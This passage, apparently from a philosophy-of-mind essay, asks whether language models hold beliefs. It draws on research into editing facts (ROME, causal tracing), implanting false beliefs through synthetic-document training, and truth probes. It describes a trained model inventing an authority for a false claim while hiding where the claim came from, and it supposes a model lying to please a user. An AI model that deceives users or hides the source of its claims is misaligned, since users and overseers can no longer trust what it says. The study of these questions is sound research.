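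Dennett also explains what Tom lacks in terms of belief. He holds that a belief is something a person has endorsed, actively or by default, because it fits with the rest of her beliefs. He was responding to a dispute between the philosophers Alasdair MacIntyre, who denied that anyone could cause a belief by brainwashing or drugs, and Antony Flew, who replied that a person's present and future dispositions make something a belief, however she came by it. Dennett accepts that a surgeon might induce a large network of false beliefs, but whether they lasted as beliefs would depend on "their capacity to win contests against conflicting claims". Researchers can now test whether beliefs inserted into language models hold up against conflicting claims.

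### Tracing a stored fact

To insert a fact the way the neurocryptographer does, one first has to know where to write. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the places where a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
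2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the lists of numbers for the words "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried much of the missing information.

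Researchers repeat the restored run for each token and layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports such a trace on the words "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.4 (an invented figure), it would recover 0.399 of the lost 0.922, or about 43 per cent.

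Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Some activations just before the prediction had large effects, as expected, because by then the model has nearly produced its answer. Surprisingly, so did a second group in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the small networks that transform each token's list separately. The researchers concluded that these networks work as a memory. Given a representation of the Space Needle, they output facts about it, and attention later carries the relevant one to the end of the sentence.

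### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues then changed the memory. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, takes a table of weights, W, from one of the small networks. It treats the input to the table as a key, which stands for the subject, and the output as a value, which stands for what the model associates with the subject. To put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they

1. find the key k by averaging the network's internal numbers over 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name,
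2. search for a value v that makes the model continue with "Rome" after varied openings, while leaving its answers to "Eiffel Tower is a" nearly unchanged, and
3. replace W with

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The term v − Wk is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The edit uses C, which records which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, to disturb other memories as little as possible.

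This example uses invented numbers and leaves out C. Keys have two numbers, k₁ and k₂, and values have one number for Paris and one for Rome. Before the edit, the Paris number is 4k₁ + 4k₂ and the Rome number is always 0. The researchers want the tower's key, (1, 0), to give (0, 4) instead of (4, 0). The formula changes the Paris number to 4k₂ and the Rome number to 4k₁.

| Subject in the text | Key | Paris, Rome before | Paris, Rome after |
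|---|---|---|---|
| "the Eiffel Tower" | (1, 0) | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| "the Louvre" | (0.1, 1) | 4.4, 0 | 4, 0.4 |
| "the famous tower by the Seine" | (0, 1) | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome affects another subject only to the extent that the subject's key, the vector that represents it at the edited layer, overlaps with the tower's key. The model therefore still places the Louvre in Paris, as it should, but it also still places the tower in Paris when given a description of the tower that has a different key.

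Meng and colleagues report on their project page that after they edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model answered a question about travel from Berlin as though the tower were there and suggested Roman sights nearby. They take such results to show that the model has learned a fact, not just how to say a sentence.

To measure this, they compiled 21,919 false statements, each with paraphrases and with similar subjects whose answers the edit should not change. They tested GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. After an edit, the model preferred the new answer to the true one practically every time for the edited wording, and 96.4 per cent of the time for paraphrases. For the similar subjects, it preferred the true answer 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before any edit. Retraining a single layer on the new sentence in the ordinary way also inserted it every time, but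 the model then preferred the true answer for only 40.4 per cent of the similar subjects.

Some edited models also made up further claims, like the Tom who tells stories about Sam. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Neither claim was part of the edit. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will guess such details without basis.

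The model need not have stored these claims before it wrote them. Dennett points out that a person believes indefinitely many things about salt, such as that it is not green and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. No brain can store them all, so people must work most of them out when needed. An inserted belief could therefore meet Dennett's standard if it generates the right supporting beliefs on demand. However, the claims about Lister and the vaccine are weak evidence that the model has revised its view of Curie, because a language model would write similar things about any physician of the period.

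### Edits in other places

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in roughly the layers that tracing had identified, and took this to confirm that the facts were located there. They compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared them for each fact.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) used 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could complete correctly. For each fact and each of nine layers, the study measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to the layer and how well a ROME edit worked there. An edit's score was the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49/0.98 = 0.5.

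If it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it, edits should score higher in the layers that tracing indicates. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit scores was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8. Edits scored 99 per cent on average at layer 6 and over 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But these high scores also count against the idea that edits need to target where a fact is stored, because they include layers where tracing showed little effect.

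Hase and colleagues got similar results with other models, editing methods and ways of tracing. They also tried four variants of the task. Tracing predicted success best in the variant that, like tracing, used a noisy version of the subject's name, but even then the choice of layer mattered far more.

A successful edit at layer 6 shows that information about the Eiffel Tower's location passes through layer 6 on its way to the answer. It doesn't show that the original fact was stored there, because an edit can work at any layer the information passes through. Editing a fact is therefore poor evidence for propositional modularity, the view that the belief that the tower is in Paris has its own separate state. It also breaks Dennett's link between reading and writing, since researchers can write a fact into a place where they have not found it.

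### What else a believer would conclude

A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would normally accept a good deal more:

- The tower is in Italy, and is no longer, or never was, one of the sights of Paris.
- Someone in Berlin who wants to climb it should travel to Rome.
- It is closer to the Colosseum than to the Louvre.
- Rome has a famous iron tower, and its name is the Eiffel Tower.
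- "La tour Eiffel" is in Rome too, since that is the same tower.

The edit produces the expected answers about the trip from Berlin and the nearby sights. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of some other implications, mostly with GPT-2. The edited model placed the tower in Rome only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When the prompt started with Rome instead, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and prompts about Paris still brought up the Eiffel Tower. An edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux had no effect when the prompt described her by one of her films. After another edit, the model wrote that cheese came from something other than milk, but its answers about *fromage* did not change. Some edits did spread to cheddar or feta, though not in a logical pattern, and the author warns that the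 results depend heavily on the wording of the prompts.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that, in GPT-2 XL and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, ROME did far worse on reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited statement itself. It concludes that what ROME changes looks more like brittle patterns of words than factual knowledge.

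An edit's ripple effects are the further changes it should cause. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term and RippleEdits, a set of questions that test whether facts related to an edited one change as they should. Prominent editing methods often failed to make consistent changes, even though the questions cover only a small fraction of the possible effects and none more than two steps from the edited fact. Work on the problem continued in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

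### Which consequences should follow

Testing an edit for ripple effects requires knowing what those effects should be. The Eiffel Tower was built in Paris for the 1889 world's fair. If a model is edited to place it in Rome, perhaps somebody moved it, or perhaps it was always there and the history books are wrong. Hase and others raise this difficulty in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). Earlier researchers had treated editing as a case of what philosophers call belief revision, the problem of how a rational person should change her other beliefs when she accepts a new one. The paper lists twelve open problems with this approach. One is that users want to make any edit they like, but some edits have many unknown consequences. Another is that claims in existing tests, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are too vague to determine exactly what follows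 from them. Several problems concern the assumption that language models have beliefs to edit.

Probabilities can make the question precise. Suppose that, before the edit, the probability that someone had moved the tower to Rome was one in a million, and the probability that it had always stood there was one in ten million (the numbers are invented). If these are the only two ways for the tower to be in Rome, a rational reviser who accepts that it is there should give the first a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. She should therefore remain fairly sure that it was built in Paris, and she would fail a test whose expected answer was "It was built in Rome."

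Like Davidson's carpenter with his three rods, the reviser has to decide which of her other beliefs to give up. The answer depends on how firmly she holds each of them, and the edited sentence doesn't settle it. This is holism about evidence, which a realist about content can accept.

### Training on synthetic documents

Researchers can also train a model further on thousands of invented documents that take a false claim for granted, instead of rewriting one association. The model learns from these documents, which might be news reports, textbook chapters or scientific articles, much as it learned everything else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested a version of this method, adapted from earlier work by Wang and others, against two alternatives. One asserted the claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 texts written for the purpose. The other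 was AlphaEdit, a more recent method that edits weights directly.

The researchers first wrote several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, including its background and likely effects. This meant deciding on consequences that a single edited sentence leaves open. If the claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, they had to specify whether the year gets longer or something prevents that. They then generated 40,000 documents from the description and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model brought up the claim when nobody had asked about it.

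In most experiments they implanted one of 24 false claims at a time in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The claims fell into four groups by plausibility, for example:

| Kind of claim | Example | Could a specially trained probe still detect the implanted claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
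| False but conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used inserted claims in tasks that didn't mention them. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The models had to write software for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Models with the claim in their instructions and models trained on documents usually answered as if it were true. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

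To test how robust the inserted belief was, the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should rely on common sense, asked it to find the error in a passage containing the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models with the claim in their instructions often abandoned it. Models trained on documents asserting the claim usually kept it unless it was blatantly false, and some defended it with details from the invented world. In a different model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning before answering also made no consistent difference.

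An ordinary truth probe trained on general knowledge mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims were implanted through instructions or documents. So the probe gave similar results for models that would later defend a claim and models that would drop it.

The results in the table come from a stricter test on an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the model and also used 20 facts it already knew. They trained a probe to pick out the false claims, testing it each time on a subject left out of the training. Even when the probe succeeded, the model may still have believed the claim, because the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement sounded, and the synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

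The model trained on the inverse cube law showed two of Tom's reactions. It used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Testing the model only on physics problems would have suggested that the belief had been inserted successfully.

### A belief for the length of a prompt

Retraining a model for each claim is expensive. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model, a version of Qwen3-8B, to believe any claim that appears in a marked place at the start of its instructions. The training data were again synthetic documents, now covering as many as ten thousand different claims, and each document came after a claim that it treated as true. Sutradhar and Roger then tested the model on claims it had not been trained on.

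They counted an answer as a sign of belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned that it came from the instructions. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9 per cent of the time. The trained model met it 65 per cent of the time after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. In one case the trained model used a new claim in a programming task, invented an authority for it, and dismissed the truth as outdated. When challenged, it gave up claims more readily than models trained on documents about a single claim.

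Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the middle layers into the words they most resemble, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These were much more common when the original model processed a false claim than when the trained model did, so the trained model did not seem to be reciting a claim it represented as false. In further training, they rewarded the model for not mentioning where the claim came from. This made its behaviour look more like belief but, as they admit, also made their main measure harder to trust.

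This is the closest anyone has come to writing one sentence into Tom's brain. No document stated what followed from the new claim, and the model made up the support itself, as Straumanis thought Tom might. It could do this because it had been trained on thousands of other claims and already had information about the subjects involved. The result is not a standing belief, because the model stops holding the claim when the instructions are removed.

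### Failed edits

A holist can say that the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't believe that the tower is there, because so little else about the model fits that belief. An opponent can say that the model has the belief but reasons badly. People also fail to draw consequences from what they believe. A man who knows that his dentist has moved may still drive to the old address out of habit, and we don't conclude that he didn't know.

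The comparison by Slocum and colleagues counts against the opponent's explanation. When they put the claim in a base model's instructions, the model drew distant consequences from it, so it could reason well enough from the claim. When they instead edited the claim into the same base model with AlphaEdit, it mostly failed to draw such consequences. Unless the edits damaged the model's reasoning in general, they had not given it the claim in a form it could use.

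This does not yet establish content holism. A realist can say that ROME never inserted a belief. It changed what the model retrieves when given one name, but left in place the associations that lead from Paris, or from a description, to the tower. On this account, the edit fails because it replaces only one of several stored associations, and a method that replaced them all would succeed. Moderate holists can agree about the mechanism and add that a state with so few of the usual connections is a belief about the tower's location only to a small degree.

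Neither side has reason to doubt that the model's word "Rome" still refers to Rome. As with Tom, the edit leaves the model's knowledge of towers and cities intact. The model's failures therefore concern whether it accepts a proposition, and they don't help settle what gives the proposition's parts their content.

### Successful edits

The implanted claims about cakes and concrete do not refute moderate holism either. On that view, a model with enough background can gain one belief at a time, as Henry can gain a belief about his car keys, and a 70-billion-parameter model has plenty of background about ovens.

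They do cast doubt on Dennett's claim that a surgeon would have to wire in many beliefs to wire in one. The claim is plausible for Tom because everything he remembers about his childhood rules out a brother. It is much less plausible for news. Somebody who reads that Indonesia has withdrawn an application gains one belief and a few obvious consequences, and she already has the other beliefs needed to support it. Dennett's claim still holds if it means that the supporting beliefs must be present, wherever they came from.

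Two findings by Slocum and colleagues fit Dennett's view well, but a realist who rejects holism would expect them too. Training on varied documents made the model apply a claim more widely than training on paraphrases of the description did. This would be expected if a belief needs connections to many other topics, but varied examples also help a network retrieve almost anything. Implanted claims were also less stable the more they conflicted with what the model already knew, as Dennett predicted about contests with conflicting claims. But it takes more evidence to overturn a well-supported belief than a poorly supported one, however the two beliefs get their content.

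Extreme holism fares worse, although no experiment here refutes it. When Meng and colleagues check that an edited model still places the Louvre in Paris, they assume that the model can have the same belief about the Louvre before and after the edit. An extreme holist has to deny this. She can say only that ROME altered beliefs about similar subjects less than retraining a single layer did. That comparison requires a measure of similarity between contents, which nobody has supplied.

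## Whether the located states are beliefs

Slocum and colleagues found that an ordinary truth probe classified implanted claims as true both in models that would defend them and in models that soon gave them up. So a verdict of "true" doesn't show that a model has a settled belief. It could mean at least four things:

- The sentence is true.
- Most people accept it.
- The surrounding text treats it as true.
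- The model believes it.

All four hold of "Paris is in France" in an ordinary geography text, and of most sentences that researchers can label with confidence. To tell them apart, a researcher needs cases in which only one of them holds. These cases are invented:

| Case | True | Widely accepted | Treated as true by the text | Believed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The new bridge is open", about a remote bridge that opened after the model's training data ended | yes | no | no | no |
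| "Red makes bulls angry", when the model tells a farmer that the colour of his coat doesn't matter | no | yes | no | no |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", in a novel, when the model still sends a real tourist to Paris | no | no | yes | no |
| "The village has a railway station", about a tiny village without one, when the model plans every journey there by train | no | no | no | yes |

If a probe outputs "true" for many cases like the one about bulls, it is probably detecting popular opinion. The same reasoning applies to the other rows.

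A probe could pass the test with the bridge only by luck, because nothing in the model depends on whether the bridge has opened. A probe can detect truth only as far as the training text recorded it. But a state can have the function of marking truth and still be wrong in some cases. Millière and Buckner explain this with a frog whose neural state occurs when a fly passes, and occasionally when a bee does. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Many theorists therefore hold that a state represents what evolution or learning gave it the function of detecting.

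For a language model, this makes the answer depend on training. Training on text rewards states that help predict what writers will say, and writers repeat popular errors. Millière and Buckner describe an argument that later training can give states a function concerned with the world itself, because people's ratings favour accurate answers. If so, a probe might detect popular opinion before the later training and something closer to truth afterwards. Researchers could test this with sentences like the one about bulls.

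The probe that Schouten and colleagues tested seems to have detected a mixture, because calling a premise incorrect reduced the premise's effect on the score without removing it.

A researcher can fill in the first three columns of the table from an encyclopedia, a survey and the text, but for the last column she has to find out what the model does with the sentence.

### States below the level of belief

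Many states influence what people do without being beliefs. In 1978 Stich called such states subdoxastic, roughly "below belief". One of his examples is the rules of grammar that many linguists think a speaker's brain stores and applies. An English speaker immediately hears that something is wrong with "The keys to the cabinet is missing", but may be unable to state the rule it breaks.

Suppose an English speaker's brain stores a rule of the language that she can't report. The rule is also cut off from her general reasoning. Suppose she comes to believe that if English has this rule, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but she could have done so at once if she had believed that English has the rule.

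We can apply both tests to the state that marks Greg as living in Italy. A researcher could test whether the state is available for reasoning by asking which currency Greg should carry when he flies home. The model usually answers correctly when asked where Greg lives, though a misleading instruction made its answers less accurate than the probes of Feng and colleagues. That doesn't make the state subdoxastic in the way grammar rules are, because speakers can't report those rules under any conditions. The state is more like the memory of a witness who answers wrongly because of a leading question.

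The state that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier detected in OPT-6.7b is a better candidate for a state the model does not use, since the model's own answers were hardly better than guesses. But the researchers asked for answers in only one way, and the model might have used the state to answer another kind of question.

Mrs T could report that McKinley was assassinated but could infer almost nothing from it. A state can therefore resemble a belief in being reportable and a grammar rule in supporting few inferences, and no sharp line separates the two kinds.

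### Whether the model uses the state

Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires the model to use the state to produce its output. One worry about Othello-GPT was that a probe might compute the board from a record of the moves. Goldstein and Levinstein add that even if the network does represent the board, the probe might rely on some other trace of the board that the network does not use.

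Researchers can investigate both possibilities by changing the activation. In Goldstein and Levinstein's simplified example, one number in the activation is 1 if a square is black, 0 if empty and −1 if white. Researchers give the network a series of moves that makes the square black, then change the 1 to −1. If the network's predictions change as they should for a white disc, the network uses that number.

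Marks and Tegmark's experiment with shifted activations showed that a probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much the model relies on what the probe detects.

Millière and Buckner describe a further test based on mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If it did so because it represented the subject as plural, a probe for grammatical number should output "plural", and shifting the activation towards "singular" should correct the verb. Researchers could apply the same test to factual errors. When a model asserts something false, its truth probe should classify the sentence as true, and shifting the activation towards "false" should make the model withdraw the claim. If the probe already classifies the sentence as false, the mistake came from somewhere else in the network.

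Even a state that passes these tests may guide only one kind of output, whereas Sydney's belief about the beer affects what she says, where she walks and what she buys. According to Millière and Buckner, Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that current methods don't jointly meet the four conditions they propose. Goldstein and Levinstein also regard the evidence that language models have beliefs as inconclusive.

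### Why probes and answers disagree

Some researchers took the greater accuracy of probes to show that models "know" the truth and say something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined whether this was the right explanation. In their opening example, a model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its activations favours "no". (Sting is a singer whose band was called the Police.)

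They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both far weaker than current models, on three sets of questions. They compared each model's own answers with those of a linear probe trained on labelled examples, and also tried a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. The figures for GPT-J are the percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
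| Yes-or-no questions based on web searches | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Science exam questions | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| True and false factual claims | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a probe can do better than the model's answers:

- In confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer with confidence while the probe is unsure. For example, the model might give the right answer a probability of 0.05 and the probe 0.52.
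- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model does better on others, but the probe's share is larger.
- In "deception", both are confident and only the probe is right, for example with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they don't mean the model has any intention to deceive.

Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. On the web and science questions, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only the factual claims produced a significant number of cases that looked like deception, and the probe also made many errors there. The probes' probabilities were much better calibrated than the models'.

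A weighted average of the probe's and the model's answers beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and question set. This would be hard to explain if the probe had simply detected a belief that the model failed to report. Liu and colleagues conclude that the probe and the model's answers draw on partly different routes through the network. The comparison was also uneven, because only the probe had seen many labelled examples. When they trained GPT-2 XL on such examples, its answers were 6.9 per cent more accurate than the probe's on the science questions, 4.0 per cent more accurate on the factual claims, and 1.7 per cent less accurate on the web questions.

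The researchers used only one question format for each experiment and think a better one might have changed the results considerably, especially for the factual claims. But their classification still applies to newer models. When a probe disagrees with a model's answer, the model may have concealed what it believes, or it may have no settled belief.

### Predicting decisions from a single belief

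A researcher could instead look at whether a model's many responses fit together, without using a probe. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether an observer could work out one degree of belief from some of a model's responses and use it to predict the others. They chose three settings:

- In kidney-disease screening, the model reads about a patient from a national health survey and decides whether to test for chronic kidney disease.
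- In Werewolf, a game in which one player secretly has the role of the werewolf, the model reads what a player has seen so far and decides, for example, whether to vote someone out.
- In social science forecasting, the model reads about two versions of an experiment, predicts which will produce the higher average result, and decides which to follow up.

The researchers gave the model 16 prompts for each of the 500 cases in each setting. Three asked how likely something was, such as a certain player being the werewolf, and the other 13 asked for decisions. Most of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to act if the probability was above 20 per cent, the second offered a bet that gained four points if the event occurred and lost one if it didn't, and the third said that a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who wants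 the best average result should act in the same cases under all three prompts.

Smolin and Wilder represent the model's degree of belief by a number z between 0 and 1. For each decision, they assume that

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z)),

where P is the probability that the model acts. The numbers α and β, which they estimate from data, describe how the model responds to that prompt. Suppose, with invented values, that β is 2 and α is 2.77. Then the model acts half the time when z is 0.2, about 16 per cent of the time when z is 0.1, and about 88 per cent of the time when z is 0.4.

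They require β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes the model more likely to act. Without a restriction like this, the test would be trivial, because a single number can encode any pattern of behaviour if the decoding rule is complicated enough.

For the strongest models, the method had a concordance index between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of cases, and it accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in responses. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, the answer to a single question about probability gave the researchers more than 90 per cent of the predictive success they got from all the model's other responses.

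The method also predicted the strongest models' decisions in a setting or with a form of instruction that the researchers had left out when estimating the numbers. Weaker models often treated equivalent prompts differently, for instance by requiring a higher probability before betting, but these differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every setting, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Typically, about half the variation in the answers for a case depended on which passage the model had written. So the belief seems to come partly from the trained weights and partly from the reasoning in a particular conversation.

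These results are good evidence that the strongest models' decisions about one unknown fact are consistent with each other. They don't contradict Filbry and colleagues' finding that models' probabilities for related events allowed Dutch books, because two probabilities can rank cases correctly and still add up to 1.1 when they should add up to 1.

Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A holist could have a more specific reason for doubt. The prompts largely specify the model's goal, and each case involves only one unknown fact, so the study doesn't test whether the model's belief that a player is the werewolf leads it to other conclusions, such as that the player lied earlier. But the study does suggest a test for probes. If a truth probe detects what the model believes, its score for "This player is the werewolf"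 should follow z even when z is wrong.

### Attitudes without a verdict about minds

Chalmers proposes that researchers describe a system's propositional attitudes before settling whether it has a mind, a programme he calls propositional interpretability. This requires more than listing the concepts active in a network. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might represent that it should kill humans or that it should not.

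The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. In Chalmers's chess example, the log records that the system has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. A fuller log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. Current probes fall well short, partly because it isn't clear how to extend them to goals.

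The entries in the log would record generalized propositional attitudes, a broad category that includes a thermostat registering the temperature. Chalmers also includes map-like states, which represent the world without having the structure of a sentence. Researchers can therefore agree on what to write in the log even if they disagree about whether a model has beliefs.

Deciding whether the located states are beliefs would still require a theory of which attitudes a system has. Chalmers says that nobody has a complete one, though he expects it to involve both the causes and the effects of the system's states.

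Hilary Putnam used a thought experiment to argue that content also depends on a system's surroundings. He imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if their brains are just like ours. If he is right, a log compiled only from a network's activations would leave out part of the content. Chalmers thinks that mental states also have "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system, and that this is often enough for a log. An entry might then be about "the clear liquid around here" instead of water.

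For thought, though not for perception, Chalmers favours a theory on which inferential role is central. On that theory, someone logging a system's states would have to consider its other states before recording the content of any one. Chalmers also expects AI systems to obey some version of the principle that a system does what it believes will get it what it wants, because this principle is plausibly part of what believing and wanting are. So his approach postpones the question of whether a system has a mind, but the reasons for holism remain.

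### Sting the police officer

Suppose a strong model says that Sting is a police officer, while its truth probe confidently classifies "Sting is a police officer" as false. To sharpen the conflict in the original example, suppose the model also suggests him as a speaker for a police conference and asks which force he serves in.

As Goldstein and Levinstein describe interpretivism, a system's beliefs are the views that would have to be true for its actions to promote its goals, and its internal states aren't directly relevant. On this view the model believes that Sting is a police officer, since that best explains the conference invitation. If it described him as a singer in other conversations, an interpretivist could say that each conversation involves a separate believer. Or she could say that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that it lied about Sting because the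 user seemed to want him at the conference. Its belief would then be the one the probe suggests.

An interpretivist who follows Davidson must deny that a model could have a belief that would never show in anything it might do. Lewis's interpreter could count the probe's result as evidence, but only together with everything else about the model. If each conversation has its own believer, the interpretivist also can't say that the model as a whole has a lasting belief about Sting.

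In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that beliefs are like personality traits. Being an extravert means being disposed to act and react as extraverts do, whatever in the brain is responsible. Similarly, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them and think less of a friend's taste when she wears them. An alien with all these dispositions would have the belief, no matter how different it was from us inside.

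On this view, belief in the full sense involves conscious experience, and Schwitzgebel expects no agreement soon about whether machines have any. He therefore introduces "belief*", which leaves experience out. A language model believes* that P if it

- consistently says that P when asked,
- often says or relies on P when P is relevant,
- rarely denies P or claims not to know,
- draws conclusions from P together with its other beliefs*, and
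- keeps to all this unless it receives new evidence.

The model that keeps treating Sting as an officer believes* that he is one. If its answers changed with the wording of the question, it would be an in-between case, with no further fact about what it really believed*. In 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models met these conditions for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and, later in the same reply, cobalt. Smolin and Wilder found steadier decisions in newer models, which suggests that the range of beliefs* has grown.

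Schwitzgebel cannot say that the located state is the belief, even if it produces all the relevant dispositions, but he doesn't see this as a loss. Suppose we decided that people with unusual brains only "schmelieve" that dungarees are hideous, while others believe it. Because we care about how people act, feel and reason, we would soon want a word for what the two groups have in common, and we would use it as we now use "belief".

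A representationalist holds that a belief has to play the right causal role, so whether the state is a belief depends on what else it does. Suppose the state that marks the sentence as false also makes the model leave Sting out when it lists famous police officers, and changing the state makes the model include him. Then the representationalist can say that the model believes Sting is not an officer and misreports its belief. If the state has no effect on anything the model does, she should say that it isn't a belief.

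Goldstein and Levinstein think a representationalist can settle this question more easily than an interpretivist can, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. They add that the representationalist still faces a version of the interpretivist's difficulty, since a state that doesn't guide behaviour consistently across prompts may not count as a belief. She therefore can't treat a probe's output alone as showing what the model believes. The causal role she requires of a belief involves the model's other beliefs and its goals, so she accepts a kind of holism about believing even if she rejects holism about content.

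### What a lesser label would leave open

If the state that marks the sentence about Sting as false were isolated enough, all three could refuse to call it a belief. This defence is too easy for a holist, because if she disqualifies every state that lacks connections with other attitudes, no experiment could find a counterexample. Her thesis would then be true because of how she uses the word "belief", and it would not explain how states come to have content.

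Calling a state something less than a belief also doesn't take away its content. In Chalmers's broad sense, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, but it has hardly any other attitudes. If its state has content in the same sense as Sydney's belief about the beer, then a state can have content without a large pattern of other attitudes, and holism about all contentful states would be false. Holism about belief could survive, but holists would have to explain why beliefs need such a pattern to have content when simpler states don't.

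Davidson would answer that information about the temperature is merely "represented in the system", as flight times are in an airline computer. On this view, the thermostat's state is about temperature only because people built it and read it that way. This is plausible for a device whose designers chose what each part stands for, but less so for a truth direction, which no engineer assigned and which researchers discovered only after training. A holist who wants to treat thermostats and truth directions alike needs a further argument, for example that a state has content of its own only if the system can correct it in light of its other states.

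Stich's grammar rules are a harder case for the opponent of holism. They are isolated from the speaker's beliefs but not from one another, since her brain applies many of them together to understand a single sentence. A holist can therefore say that their contents depend on other contentful states, though not on beliefs. A holist can say the same of the states that probes have located in language models, since those networks also represent many other things. So even if we count the located states as contentful states of a lesser kind, they aren't isolated enough to be counterexamples to content holism.
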